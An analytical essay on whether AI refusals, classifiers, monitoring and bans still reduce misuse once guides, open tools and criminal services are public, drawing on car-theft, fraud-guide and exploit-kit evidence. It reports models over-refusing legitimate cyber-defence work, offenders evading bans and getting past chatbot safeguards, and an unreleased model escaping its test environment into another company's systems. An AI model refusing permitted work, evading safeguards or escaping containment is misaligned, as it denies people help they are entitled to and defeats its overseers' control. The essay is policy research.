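# Whether AI Model Safeguards Still Matter Once Misuse Guides Are Public

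## What safeguards, guides and open tools each do

AI model safeguards are measures that developers use to hinder misuse of their models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to decline harmful requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, look for patterns of abuse, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Most of the acts they hope to hinder, including fraud, hacking, harassment, faking sexual images and making weapons, are older than the models. Someone who wants to do one of these things can often find a public written guide, a video or a free program, or pay someone else to do it. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have also traded advice on getting guarded models to help.

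Informed people disagree about whether a safeguard still does any good once misuse guides are public. Some think a refusal is pointless when people can find the method with a search. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) described this as a "principle of substitution", under which a model adds to a danger only if it provides information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. On this view, stopping a model from explaining gunpowder achieves nothing, because an encyclopedia and at least one well-known novel explain it too. 1a3orn was arguing against bans on freely downloadable models, not against refusals as such, but the principle applies to both. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics about AI and biological weapons similarly argued that the models offered little that an ordinary search engine did not.

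The other camp holds that small obstacles stop most people. In *Beware Trivial Inconveniences*, Scott Alexander (2009) described getting around the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, from an internet café with a free online service. Alexander thought anyone able to follow some instructions could do the same. In Alexander's account, this doesn't worry the censors, because a little inconvenience is enough to discourage casual exploration. Shops likewise sell an $800 television with a $200 rebate, expecting many buyers never to send in the form. *Levels of Friction*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), extended the idea into a scale that includes things that happen by default, things that are legal but annoying, and things that governments will go to extreme lengths to stop. Its main example is sports betting in the United States, which went from annoying to nearly effortless. Participation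 then rose sharply.

Friction here means the time, money, skill or risk that an obstacle adds without making an act impossible. The two sides disagree about how much friction is enough to matter. 1a3orn dismisses the danger from a model if another source can replace it "with only a little inconvenience", while Alexander argues that a little inconvenience can have a large effect.

Neither text settles the matter for crime. Alexander's evidence is mostly anecdotes about shoppers and web users, plus one experiment in which auction bidders offered twice as much when they paid by credit card. Offenders may behave differently. Alexander grants that the firewall does not stop people who already distrust the government and look for foreign sites, and someone intent on fraud or revenge may be more like them than like a shopper who forgot to post a form. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes,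 Collier and Thomas, 2026) offers more direct evidence, drawn from what people on cybercrime forums wrote about AI between late 2022 and mid-2026. It concludes that safeguards add useful friction even where people can get round them fairly easily, which supports the view that they still matter. It also finds that beginners had little use for AI coding tools when ready-made attack scripts were available, which supports the opposite view.

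### Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans

A refusal is a model declining a request because its developer trained it to. The training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so copies of the model also have the tendency to refuse. The model can use only the text of the request, the conversation before it, and any standing instructions from the business that deployed it. That text doesn't establish who is typing, whether they own the computer they want to test, or what they will do with the answer.

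*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help legitimate defenders. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of prompts that did not. They refused most often when students wanted to close off a system's weak points (43.8%) or analyse malicious software (34.3%). They never refused to help read activity logs.

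Models refused more often when students mentioned that they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition (21.8%) than when they did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed these explanations and gave the models the same tasks again, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the gap cannot be due only to students explaining themselves more when they asked for riskier things. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat a claim of authority as a trick, since attackers make the same claim.

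Predicting refusals from a list of suspicious words and claims of authority worked barely better than guessing, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning raised the score to 0.827. Refusals of requests therefore seem to depend on how closely they resemble harmful requests, which is more sophisticated than matching keywords but still some way from judging intent. This means a defender's question that looks like an attack gets refused, while an attacker's question that looks like ordinary office work does not.

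Defenders have begun to complain that safeguards slow them down too. *The Safety Penalty* (2026), by Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, describes an incident in July 2026 in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with their usual cloud model, but it refused the forensic request, and they lost time switching to a model they could run themselves. Cisco Talos uses the case to argue that security teams should control their own models. It is only one case, but it shows that a safeguard hinders everyone who looks like an offender, including some people who need to act quickly.

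A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks prohibited ones. It has two advantages over refusal training: the developer can adjust it without retraining the model, and, if it screens answers, it can block a harmful one even when the request looked innocent. But it can only judge the text. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, makes the general point that no single signal can prove legitimate intent and that nobody can take a claim of authorisation at face value. In the study by Hughes and colleagues, much of what forum members wanted from AI was generic programming, such as fixing an error or writing a routine script. Neither refusal training nor a classifier, however well tuned, can catch such requests, because they contain nothing objectionable, whatever the finished program is for.

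Monitoring means looking across many requests, and often many accounts, for patterns that no single request reveals. For example, an account that asks for four hundred letters from a bank to its customers, in six languages, is worth investigating, even though each letter would be unremarkable on its own. Monitoring usually happens after the fact, so the first few letters may already have been sent. Besides adding to offenders' workload, it raises their risk, because the developer keeps records and can give them to the police.

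An account ban shuts out a person, or at least a login and a payment card, however their next request is worded. But a banned user can get around it by using another account. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users actively resell access to the main chatbots and seek help evading bans, much as earlier generations of the same forums did for social media.

Three of these four safeguards work only while the developer controls access. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and a developer who publishes the parameters gives up monitoring, classifiers and bans for every copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains this and adds that people who hold the parameters can often reverse refusal training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight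 model, occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusals with trivial effort.

None of the four is reliable by itself. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a review of the science that many governments back, calls all current techniques for managing AI risk flawed and expects much stronger protection from layering them. That is plausible for a single guarded model, because the classifier may still catch a request that gets past the training, and an offender who gets past both may still lose the account. But layering safeguards on one route does not block the several others an offender could take.

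### From guide to paid service

A how-to guide is written or filmed instructions that let others repeat a technique. It is easy to copy and almost impossible to withdraw, and the reader has to do all the work. A workflow is a sequence of separate tools used together to reach one goal. Someone who follows a published workflow still has to obtain each tool, transfer results from one to the next, and notice when a step has gone wrong. A packaged tool is software that carries out the technique for users, who don't need to understand it. The next level up is cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of attack tools, access or finished attacks to less skilled buyers.

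Hughes and colleagues describe how cybercrime moved from self-built tools to paid services over about thirty years. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and used them to break into company and government networks. As more people came online, beginners ("skids", in forum slang) started running tools that others had written, with little idea of how they worked. The tools were hard to use, so a second business developed to help customers install and operate them. Sellers then found it more profitable to combine the tool and the help into a service, so customers no longer bought the software itself. Different groups specialised in different steps, such as breaking into systems or renting out networks of hijacked computers. Most cybercrime today relies on ready-made parts that circulate online.

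Following a misuse guide takes time and skill, while buying a service takes money and trust that a criminal will deliver. Selling a service also exposes the supplier more than publishing a guide, which needs no upkeep. A service has an operator, a payment channel and customers with complaints, all of which leave evidence for the police to find.

An AI model can explain a technique as a guide does, or write the script that a beginner would otherwise download. As an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, it can run the whole workflow. What a model adds is usually called marginal uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with it than with the best alternative. Where a free script already does the job, the uplift may be close to nothing. Hughes and colleagues found roughly this among beginners on the forums, but their evidence comes from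 forums that anyone can join, so it provides little information about closed groups and professionals.

There are now also guides to using AI models. Some teach people to get better results, for example by breaking a job into steps or checking the output. Others explain how to get past a model's safeguards. The same forum thread may do both, but the two kinds of advice have opposite effects on how much a safeguard is worth.

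### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not pass on. The stock example in biology is how to hold a pipette. A paper that 1a3orn reviews leaves open how much such skill matters. One reader with a molecular biology degree, commenting on *Propaganda or Science*, was more certain that it matters and wrote that there is a crucial difference between knowing how to make a bomb and being able to make one without losing fingers.

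Programming also requires a modest kind of tacit knowledge, a feel for where a fault probably lies and what to ask next. A forum user whom Hughes and colleagues quote warned that people who cannot code will not know which part of an AI-written program has broken, and will struggle even to ask the AI to fix it. This is why a guide can be public, accurate and free but still useless to most of its readers.

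Packaged tools and paid services require less skill from the offender. A packaged tool has its author's skill built in, at least for the situations the author foresaw, and a paid service gives the buyer access to a skilled person. An AI model falls somewhere between a book and a tutor. Unlike a guide, it can answer a follow-up question or interpret an error message, but the user has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. Hughes and colleagues found that models mostly saved time for people who already had some skill. They also found that beginners showed little enthusiasm for being taught by a chatbot, and valued the company and standing that came with learning on a forum about as much as the knowledge.

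Another commenter on *Propaganda or Science* argued that a model is useful as a tutor even when the material is free. Anyone could learn to build a web application from free material online, but it would take hours, and asking ChatGPT is far easier. The example fits software, where the model's answer is the product and the user can run it at once. It applies less well to a laboratory or workshop, where someone has to do the work by hand. Agents widen this difference because they can take over more of the steps on a computer but few of those at a bench.

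Sometimes neither kind of knowledge makes a difference. 1a3orn's other test, the "blocker principle", is whether a lack of information is what holds people back. The obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so controlling uranium does more good than censoring physics textbooks.

### A simple model of cost

A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that every would-be offender has a limit on the effort they will spend, and acts if the cheapest route costs no more than that. "Effort" here lumps together time, money, skill and risk. Three costs matter:

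- *m* is the cost of the act with the help of an unguarded AI model.
- *s* is what the safeguard adds to that cost.
- *g* is the cost through guides and open tools, without the guarded model.

Let *F(x)* be the share of offenders unwilling to spend *x*. Without the safeguard, the cheapest route costs *m* or *g*, whichever is lower. With the safeguard it costs *m* + *s* or *g*, whichever is lower. The share of offenders that the safeguard prevents is the difference between those who drop out in the two situations:

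share prevented = *F*(min(*m* + *s*, *g*)) − *F*(min(*m*, *g*))

This illustrative example assumes that offenders' spending limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that 20% of them will not spend 20 and half will not spend 50. It also assumes that using the unguarded model costs 20 and that the safeguard adds 60. The figures do not describe any real offence.

| Situation | *m* | *s* | *g* | Act without safeguard | Act with safeguard | Prevented |
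|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practical alternative to the model | 20 | 60 | over 80 | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Demanding public guide | 20 | 60 | 50 | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Easy public guide | 20 | 60 | 25 | 80% | 75% | 5% |
| Open tool as cheap as the model | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Guide to getting more out of the model | 5 | 60 | 50 | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| Guide to getting past the safeguard | 20 | 5 | 50 | 80% | 75% | 5% |

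Suppose the public guide is the demanding one, which takes 50 units of effort to use. Without a safeguard, offenders all use the AI model, which takes only 20, and 80% of would-be offenders act. The safeguard raises the effort of using the model to 80, so offenders turn to the guide, and 50% of would-be offenders are willing to make that much effort. The safeguard therefore stops the 30% whose limits lie between 20 and 50, even though the guide is public.

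If an easier guide lowers the difficulty of the public route to 25, the safeguard stops only the 5% whose limits lie between 20 and 25. Once that difficulty is 20 or less, the safeguard prevents nothing, because nobody needs the model.

The guide to getting more out of the model makes the safeguard more valuable, raising the share prevented from 30% to 45%. With the safeguard in place, half the people still act, as before, using the public route at 50. Without it, 95% would now act, because they could use the model at only 5. Good instructions for using a model are therefore a reason to guard it better, provided they do not also teach people to defeat the safeguard. A guide that does teach this, and cuts *s* from 60 to 5, leaves the safeguard preventing 5%.

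If attackers' effort limits are spread evenly and *g* is above *m*, the share prevented is the smaller of the safeguard's height (*s*) and the gap between the public route and the model (*g* − *m*). That gap is the model's marginal uplift, measured as effort saved, and it is what policymakers want to know when they ask about the "marginal risk" of releasing a model. It also limits how much misuse extra layers of safeguards can prevent. If the model takes 20 points of effort and the guide takes 50, only the first 30 points of safeguard prevent any misuse. Raising *s* from 60 to 90 stops no more attackers, but student defenders and incident responders who look like attackers face the extra 30 points.

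1a3orn's principle of substitution is right when the public route takes no more effort than the model, however easily offenders give up. When the public route takes slightly more effort, the effect depends on how many offenders have limits between the two levels, and Alexander's point about small obstacles applies. Suppose that four in five offenders have limits spread evenly between 20 and 30. The easy guide, at 25, is only five points harder to use than the model, but that difference now stops 40% of offenders instead of 5%. "The information is public" and "a small obstacle stops most people" can therefore both be true of the same offence. Mowshowitz's advice to watch relative as well as absolute friction amounts to checking how many offenders have limits in that range.

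1a3orn's blocker principle can be modeled as extra effort that every route requires. Suppose that getting the materials adds 70 units of effort, with the same even spread and demanding guide as before. Without a safeguard, the whole act takes 90 units, and 10% of offenders go through with it. With the safeguard it takes 120, and nobody does. The blocker reduces the share of offenders that the safeguard prevents from 30% to 10%, as 1a3orn would expect, but the safeguard still stops everyone the blocker let through. A large blocker makes a safeguard redundant only if the blocker stops nearly everyone by itself, or if the model saves very little effort to begin with.

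### What the arithmetic omits

The formula assumes perfect displacement, meaning that every blocked offender immediately switches to the next easiest method, target or supplier. Real offenders may not know that an alternative exists. Police action against booter services, which sell attacks to order, gives some evidence of how many blocked offenders switch. To the extent that they don't, the formula underestimates the effect of safeguards.

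It also ignores speed. If a new open tool brings *g* down from 50 to 20 after six months, the safeguard stopped 30% of offenders for six months and nobody afterwards. The value of that delay depends on what defenders did with the time. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. In mid-2026 it estimated the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

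Counting offenders also leaves out scale, since someone who offends once counts the same as someone who offends ten thousand times. A person who learns a skill from a guide keeps it, but has to find a new way past a safeguard each time the developer repairs it. Hughes and colleagues report that, from late 2024, the tricks people shared for getting past mainstream chatbots' safeguards usually worked for a few days or a week. That is long enough for somebody who needs a single answer, but somebody running a business on these tricks has to keep finding new ones. Hughes and colleagues credit safeguards mainly with hindering the growth of such operations.

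Offenders also differ in how much harm they do. A safeguard stops the least determined first, so if the most determined do most of the damage, a safeguard that stops 30% of offenders may prevent only a small part of the harm. The reader with the biology degree was unworried about uncommitted terrorists for a similar reason. Harassment could well be different, because many casual offenders can together do a great deal of damage.

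Guarded models also help with detection. An offender who uses one leaves records with a company that can read them, while an offender who follows a downloaded guide or runs a private copy of an open-weight model does not. Hughes and colleagues note that chatbots give law enforcement a possible way to monitor offenders, which the forum users had noticed too. Cisco Talos reports, without giving details, that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after developers banned them. The formula correctly counts such a group as not prevented, but it doesn't account for the developer no longer being able to see what the group is doing.

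## Car-theft videos and fraud manuals

People learned crimes from public instructions long before chatbots existed, and two cases give some idea of what such instructions do without an AI model. One is a wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts in the United States, which many people blame on videos that spread on social media in 2022. The other is the trade in fraud guides on dark-web markets, which are shopping sites reachable only with anonymising software. The car thefts are much better documented, because insurers and many police forces know the make of each stolen car and the technique worked only on some cars.

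### A flaw that thieves overlooked

An immobilizer is an electronic lock that stops an engine from starting unless the right key is present. According to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, immobilizers were standard on 92% of other brands' 2011 models in the United States but on only 17% of Hyundai and Kia models. For 2015 models, the figures were 96% and 26%. Hyundai and Kia did not make immobilizers standard on all their models until 2023.

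For years thieves took little advantage of this. The institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, counts theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, where one vehicle year is one car insured for a year. Its *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) shows that before 2020 the rate for Hyundais and Kias of model years 2011 to 2022 was close to the average for all makes, which was below three. The rate began to climb in mid-2020 and began to fall only in July 2023. For a wider range of model years, IIHS puts the rate at 11.7 in the second half of 2023, more than 11 times the rate in early 2020 and more than eight times the rate for other brands. These claims cover stolen parts and belongings as well as whole cars.

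By 2020, some of the cars had been on the road with the same flaw for nine years, but most would-be thieves apparently did not know about it. The technique needed no training or rare materials, and the cars were parked on ordinary streets, so ignorance was the main obstacle. By 1a3orn's blocker principle, a public guide should do the most harm in such a case.

### Thefts before and after the videos

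The best evidence that the videos caused thefts comes from *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024). Teenagers in Milwaukee who called themselves the "Kia boys" had been filming their thefts since 2021, but few people elsewhere noticed until about June 2022, when Google searches for the name shot up. Rollins compared thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other makes in 60 large cities, using police counts that journalists at Vice had obtained. The two groups' thefts moved in parallel until June 2022. Kia and Hyundai thefts then rose from about 10 a month in the average city to about 75, or about 64,000 extra thefts over 15 months.

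Comparing thefts with those of other makes rules out many rival explanations. If police had become less active, or young people more reckless, thefts of Hondas and Fords should have jumped too. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the videos from that of the news reports about them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that thefts in its city peaked in December 2022, after a summer of videos and the press coverage that followed.

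Rollins therefore ran a second test. If the videos spread from friend to friend, cities whose residents had more Facebook friends around Milwaukee should have seen more of them, and so had more thefts. Kia and Hyundai thefts did rise about 55% more in cities with above-median ties to Milwaukee. People also searched for "Kia boys" more in places with closer ties. Friends can pass on a technique by phone or by sharing a clip, so this is stronger evidence that the knowledge spread through social ties than that it spread by video. But the technique would have been unlikely to take off in dozens of cities in the same month through word of mouth alone.

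These appear to have been new thefts rather than substitutes for other crimes. If thieves had switched from other makes, thefts of those makes would have fallen in the better-connected cities. Rollins found that they rose slightly, and that Kias and Hyundais made up five of every six extra cars stolen there. Among 825 police departments, those in better-connected cities recorded no offsetting fall in other crimes.

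The arrest data also suggest that new people began stealing cars. Car-theft arrests of people aged 18 to 25 rose 33% more in cities with closer ties to Milwaukee than in cities with weaker ties. Arrests of minors rose 27% more, though that estimate is noisy. There was no detectable difference among people aged 31 to 35, even though the median age at arrest before the videos was 31. Criminologists warned in Fortune (2023) that arrest figures may exaggerate teenagers' role because beginners are easier to catch. Since Rollins compares cities with each other, this would distort the result only if beginners were easier to catch in the cities with closer ties to Milwaukee than in the others.

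### Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, however, thefts of the Hyundai Sonata began climbing sharply in February 2021, more than a year before the videos became popular nationally. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) summarises the study behind this finding, in which Brantingham and colleagues analysed the city's police records. Changes in Sonata thefts there helped to predict later changes in national searches for "Kia Boys", but the searches did not help to predict the thefts. The researchers think that thieves spread the technique by word of mouth during the pandemic lockdowns and that social media had little influence in the city, though they cannot rule out an effect from social media.

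A separate analysis of the same police force's records is consistent with this. In *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft*, Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues (2026) found that Kia's share of the city's stolen vehicles rose from 1.5% in 2015–2019 to 9.5% in 2021–2022, and Hyundai's from 1.6% to 7.7%. Total car theft in the city stopped rising around October 2021, about eight months before the videos became popular.

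Rollins's data also show early surges in Kia and Hyundai thefts outside Los Angeles, in Denver and in Milwaukee, where thefts rose by more than 2,500%. USAFacts found that Kias and Hyundais made up a smaller share of stolen vehicles in San Francisco and San Diego than in many other cities. The crime analyst Jeff Asher had blamed the national spike on one TikTok video, which was online for two weeks from 12 July 2022, but he withdraws much of that claim in *Why Didn’t Auto Theft Surge Everywhere All At Once?* (2026). Thefts spiked in some cities when the video appeared, in others a few months later and in others long before, and Asher does not know why. The video also cannot have started a rise that Rollins dates to June, before it was posted.

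Rollins's findings seem to conflict with those of Brantingham's team, but the two studies covered different cities. Rollins left out Los Angeles, Denver and Milwaukee because thefts there had already taken off. Brantingham's team compared thefts in Los Angeles alone with searches nationwide, which cannot show what effect the videos had in Cleveland or Atlanta. Both findings can be true if thieves in a few cities worked out the technique or heard about it from each other, and people in other cities who had no such contacts later learned it from the videos.

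The same guide can come before a rise in crime in one city and after it in another, which makes it hard to sort guides into those that cause crime and those that follow it. In Milwaukee the car-theft videos followed the thefts, since the teenagers were filming something they already did, but in most of Rollins's 60 cities the videos came first. Anyone who claims that a guide caused a crime wave therefore has to say where, and show that the crime was not already rising there. The claim is stronger if the rise was steepest where the most people saw the guide and was largely confined to the targets it covered. The evidence on the car-theft videos meets these conditions in many cities, but in Los Angeles thefts were already rising.

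### Taking down videos and fixing cars

TikTok told the Inquirer in early 2023 that it was removing videos that taught or glorified car theft. Hyundai was also asking platforms to take them down, but Fortune reported that new ones kept surfacing and fresh waves of thefts followed. That is a journalist's observation without a comparison group, but there are good reasons to expect little from removal at that stage. In Rollins's data, the effect levelled off after about eight months and did not fade. Someone who has learned a simple technique does not need to watch the video again and can show a friend. A takedown can only stop people who have not yet learned the technique, and only if no other copy is easy to find.

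In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software update that stops the engine from starting without the key, along with a window sticker to deter thieves. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared updated cars with eligible cars without the update over 2023 and 2024, adjusting for factors including model, state and the driver's age. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle.

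The effect is large, but the update is an imperfect fix. IIHS points out that it works only if the driver locks the car with the remote, which many people don't do, and that cars without a factory alarm cannot get it. Updated cars also had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before finding that the car would not start. Owners who visit a dealer for the update may also take more care of their cars in other ways, which the adjustment would not account for.

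The update cannot directly account for most of the fall in thefts. Claims for eligible cars had fallen by about 70% from their mid-2023 peak, but only about 40% of those cars had the update by December 2024. If it cut claims by 46% on the updated cars and made no difference to the others, it would have lowered total claims by about 18%. The makers estimated in mid-2024 that 60% of eligible cars had the update, which would bring the reduction to 28%.

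Claims also fell for cars without the update. If thieves had switched to unprotected Hyundais, those claims should have gone up. The institute suggests that the update and the publicity around it deterred thieves from stealing any of these cars, including those that were still easy to steal. In that case, comparing updated cars with the rest understates the update's effect, because it also protected the comparison group. Young people may instead have lost interest. When claims had barely stopped rising, the institute's Matt Moore predicted that they would drop as "the fad gets stale". Car theft was also falling overall. ConsumerAffairs' *Car thefts down in U.S. as automakers strengthen anti-theft measures* gives a drop of 16.6% for all vehicles in 2024 and 37.5% for Hyundais and Kias. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to the decline.

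Removing a car-theft video makes one source of instructions harder to find, but a thief can switch to another. Fixing the car makes the theft harder whether the thief learned the method from TikTok, a cousin or a chatbot. An AI refusal is like removing a video because it restricts only one source.

### How long a car-theft guide lasts

The theft trend may fade faster than knowledge of the method. Hyundais and Kias made up 14% of vehicle thefts in 2025, down from 23% in 2023, according to Guessing Headlights' *These Were America's Most Stolen Cars In 2025*. Yet auto connected car news (2026) reports that the Hyundai Elantra was the most stolen car in the country for the third year in a row. An Arizona television station was still covering such thefts in October 2026 (Kristianto, *Surprise family faces costly repairs after Kia stolen*).

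Brantingham and colleagues forecast that thefts of vulnerable Sonatas in Los Angeles will stay above normal until about 2042. They base this on two older cars that were easy to steal until the makers added anti-theft chips, the Toyota Camry in 1992 and the Honda Civic in 2001. Thieves went on favouring the unprotected models for 20 to 30 years, until those cars were scrapped. The researchers also expect the thefts to move into poorer neighbourhoods, where people keep old cars longer, as Walford explains.

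If they are right about the neighbourhoods, insurance figures will increasingly understate the problem. The claims data cover only cars with comprehensive insurance, which owners tend to drop as a car loses value.

The forecast is based on two earlier models and one city. But it follows from the fact that the technique works for as long as there are unprotected cars to use it on. Taking every video offline now would not change the forecast date much.

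### Fraud guides

Fraud guides are much harder to assess, because most of the available figures come from companies that sell protection against fraud. Terbium Labs (2019), a firm that searched the dark web for its clients' stolen data, analysed nearly 30,000 guides and found that criminals could buy them for less than eight dollars. A year later it surveyed three large dark-web markets and sorted their data listings into six categories. Guides accounted for 49% of the listings, far ahead of personal data at 15.6%, according to Help Net Security's *What type of data is trending on the dark web?*

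That share is better evidence of supply than of demand. A guide costs nothing to copy and a seller can list it indefinitely, while a stolen card number is worth little once its owner cancels the card. Guides would therefore accumulate on these markets even if hardly anyone bought them. Terbium had a commercial interest in the market looking big, but even an exact count of listings would not show how many people bought a guide, tried the method or made money from it.

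Cheap fraud guides probably contain methods that are common knowledge, out of date or useless. If a method reliably brought in thousands of dollars, its owner would be foolish to sell it for eight, particularly since every new user makes it more likely that a bank will notice and block it. Buyers cannot check a guide before paying, and they have nobody to complain to afterwards. Kelly reports in *Fraud Guides Available on the Dark Web are…Scamming Fraudsters* that the guides Terbium's own researchers tried to buy turned out to be scams. A beginner who pays for a bad guide loses time as well as money, which hinders fraud even without model safeguards.

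Demand has not disappeared, however. *The Dark Web Revealed* (2026), from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another company that sells fraud prevention, describes "fraud for beginners" tutorials alongside ready-made kits and bank accounts that have already passed identity checks. According to a companion page, some sellers now bundle tutorials with tools and one-to-one mentoring. These offers suggest that beginners lack tacit knowledge and the right accounts more than they lack written instructions.

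### What makes a guide dangerous

A public car-theft video probably has quite different effects from a public fraud guide. The video showed a single simple act, on a car that stayed vulnerable unless its owner took it to a dealer, and a viewer could tell within minutes whether it worked. Fraud usually takes several steps, some of them against a bank or shop that watches for that pattern and can change its checks overnight without telling anyone. A fraud guide should therefore become outdated much sooner, and its reader may not find out until the attempt fails. Published code that exploits a known software flaw probably falls in between, since a patch stops it only on machines whose owners install the patch.

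The car-theft videos and fraud guides also reach different people. Platforms showed the videos to teenagers who had not been looking for a way to steal a car. The videos offered a reward as well as a method, because teenagers could win attention online by filming their own thefts. Rollins thinks this attention was the main motive, given how young the extra offenders were and how little other crime they committed. Most people who browse a dark-web market for fraud guides have already decided to commit fraud, so a guide may help them do it but is less likely to have given them the idea. None of the vendors' figures shows that selling guides increased fraud, and the number of guides may have grown along with the number of people wanting to try it.

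Someone who asks a chatbot how to steal a car is more like the buyer of a fraud guide than a teenager scrolling through TikTok. The 64,000 extra thefts are a poor estimate of the harm a chatbot would do by answering the same question, because the chatbot would not show the answer to millions of people who never asked for it, or give them an audience for their thefts.

But the thefts do show how quickly a safeguard can lose its value. If a capable chatbot had existed in early 2021 and refused to explain the technique, the refusal would have achieved little in Los Angeles, where thieves were already teaching one another. In most other cities, it would have removed one easy source of instructions for more than a year, until the videos provided them. That delay could have been very valuable if Hyundai and Kia had used it to fix the cars, but they didn't start offering the update until February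 2023, about eight months after the videos became popular.

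## Exploit kits and published exploit code

The car-theft videos taught people how to steal a car, but an exploit kit let its customers break into computers without learning how the break-in worked. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. A kit packaged several exploits for web browsers and for plug-ins, the add-ons browsers then needed to show documents, animations and Java programs. Criminals had used kits since at least 2006, and by 2012 they had become one of the main ways of infecting computers with malicious software.

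### Roles and prices

*Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) described how the exploit kit business worked. The kit's author wrote the software and kept its exploits up to date. The customer brought a malicious program, such as one that steals passwords, and had to find victims. Other people made a living by supplying visitors, often from ordinary websites that had been hacked. The kit picked an exploit to suit each visitor's browser, so the customer never needed to know which flaw it used. If the exploit worked, the kit installed the customer's program.

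At first, authors sold kits for a one-time fee, like ordinary software. One popular kit cost $400 in late 2009, and by 2012 its prices started at $2,200. Blackhole's author then began renting out servers with the kit, the most widely used of the time, already installed. Rent ranged from $50 for the shortest period to $500 for a month, including updates and customer support. Some dealers sold finished infections, so the customer only had to supply a malicious program and pay. Hughes and colleagues describe the same shift from selling tools to selling services in cybercrime as a whole.

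Visits were cheap, with two services that Grier and colleagues examined paying website owners $0.80 to $3 per thousand. The paper also cites a success rate of 9 to 14% for Blackhole, but this comes from a few screenshots of the kit's control panel, and the researchers call it anecdotal. If one visit in ten led to an infection and a thousand visits cost $3, each infected computer would cost three cents, plus a share of the kit's rent.

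To find out how much of the infection business relied on exploit kits, the researchers took about 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous pages, and added a list of addresses that volunteers had associated with kits. In the spring of 2012, they collected more than 10,000 different malicious programs from these addresses and ran each one in an isolated system to see what it did.

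About 47% of the websites on Google's list led visitors to a kit, and Blackhole alone accounted for 28%. Another 49% led straight to a malicious program, and the researchers could not tell whether a kit was involved. The programs belonged to at least 32 families. Some stole passwords and others sold useless antivirus software, but the largest family by traffic installed other criminals' programs for a fee. These figures cover only the sites that Google had caught, and kit operators tried to hide their pages from automated searches.

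Google's warnings pressured exploit kit operators but did not stop them. Half the sites that hosted kits disappeared within about two and a half hours, and the operators kept opening new ones. Google directly listed only 22% of the final attack sites, mostly long-lived ones. It typically listed them 17 hours after they appeared. Account bans have the same weakness where a new account costs almost nothing.

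### Blackhole after its author's arrest

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, known online as Paunch, in October 2013. Lemos (2013) reported in *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators* that the service that updated the kit went offline on 4 October, along with another that hid malware from antivirus programs. Spam campaigns that directed people to Blackhole declined and had not recovered two weeks later, according to SecurityWeek's *Blackhole Exploit Kit Use Falls Off After Arrest*.

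Many of Blackhole's customers seem to have found substitutes. One large spam group switched to a rival kit. Andrew Brandt of the security firm Blue Coat told SecurityWeek that after about 10 October spammers used kits less overall and sent more malicious attachments, which need no kit because they trick the recipient into opening a file. Grier and colleagues had predicted the year before that if one kit disappeared, "a multitude of kits can take its place".

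Blackhole was in decline before police arrested its maker. By Lemos's account, it made up only 4% of the infections that the security firm Sophos recorded in August 2013 and 2% in the week after the arrest. Several other kits had already overtaken it. Sophos counted infections while Grier's team counted websites, so the two sets of figures should not be read as one series.

The kit's code later leaked, and attackers used it again. *Blackhole's back*, a news report, describes a campaign built from the leaked code and found by the security firm Malwarebytes. The campaign used a current malicious program but the same old exploits, and few computers would still have been vulnerable to them. Customers had once rented the kit for $500 a month. The leaked code was free but close to worthless, because those customers had been paying for the updates. Unlike a car-theft video, a public copy of an attack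 tool soon loses its value unless somebody skilled keeps updating it.

Exploit kits as a whole later declined too. Changes to browsers probably explain more of this decline than arrests do, although no study seems to have compared the two. The main evidence that arrests mattered less is how quickly rivals replaced Blackhole. Sophos later judged that Paunch's arrest had done little to stop new and better kits from appearing.

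Arrests may have had some wider effect by frightening buyers. On Russian forums, buyers worried that the police now had Paunch's list of customers. Jeff Williams of Dell SecureWorks argued in Lemos's report that kits made a good target for the police because there were far fewer kits than networks of hijacked computers, which the kits helped build. Police have acted against booter services many times, which makes it easier to judge from those cases how long such fear lasts.

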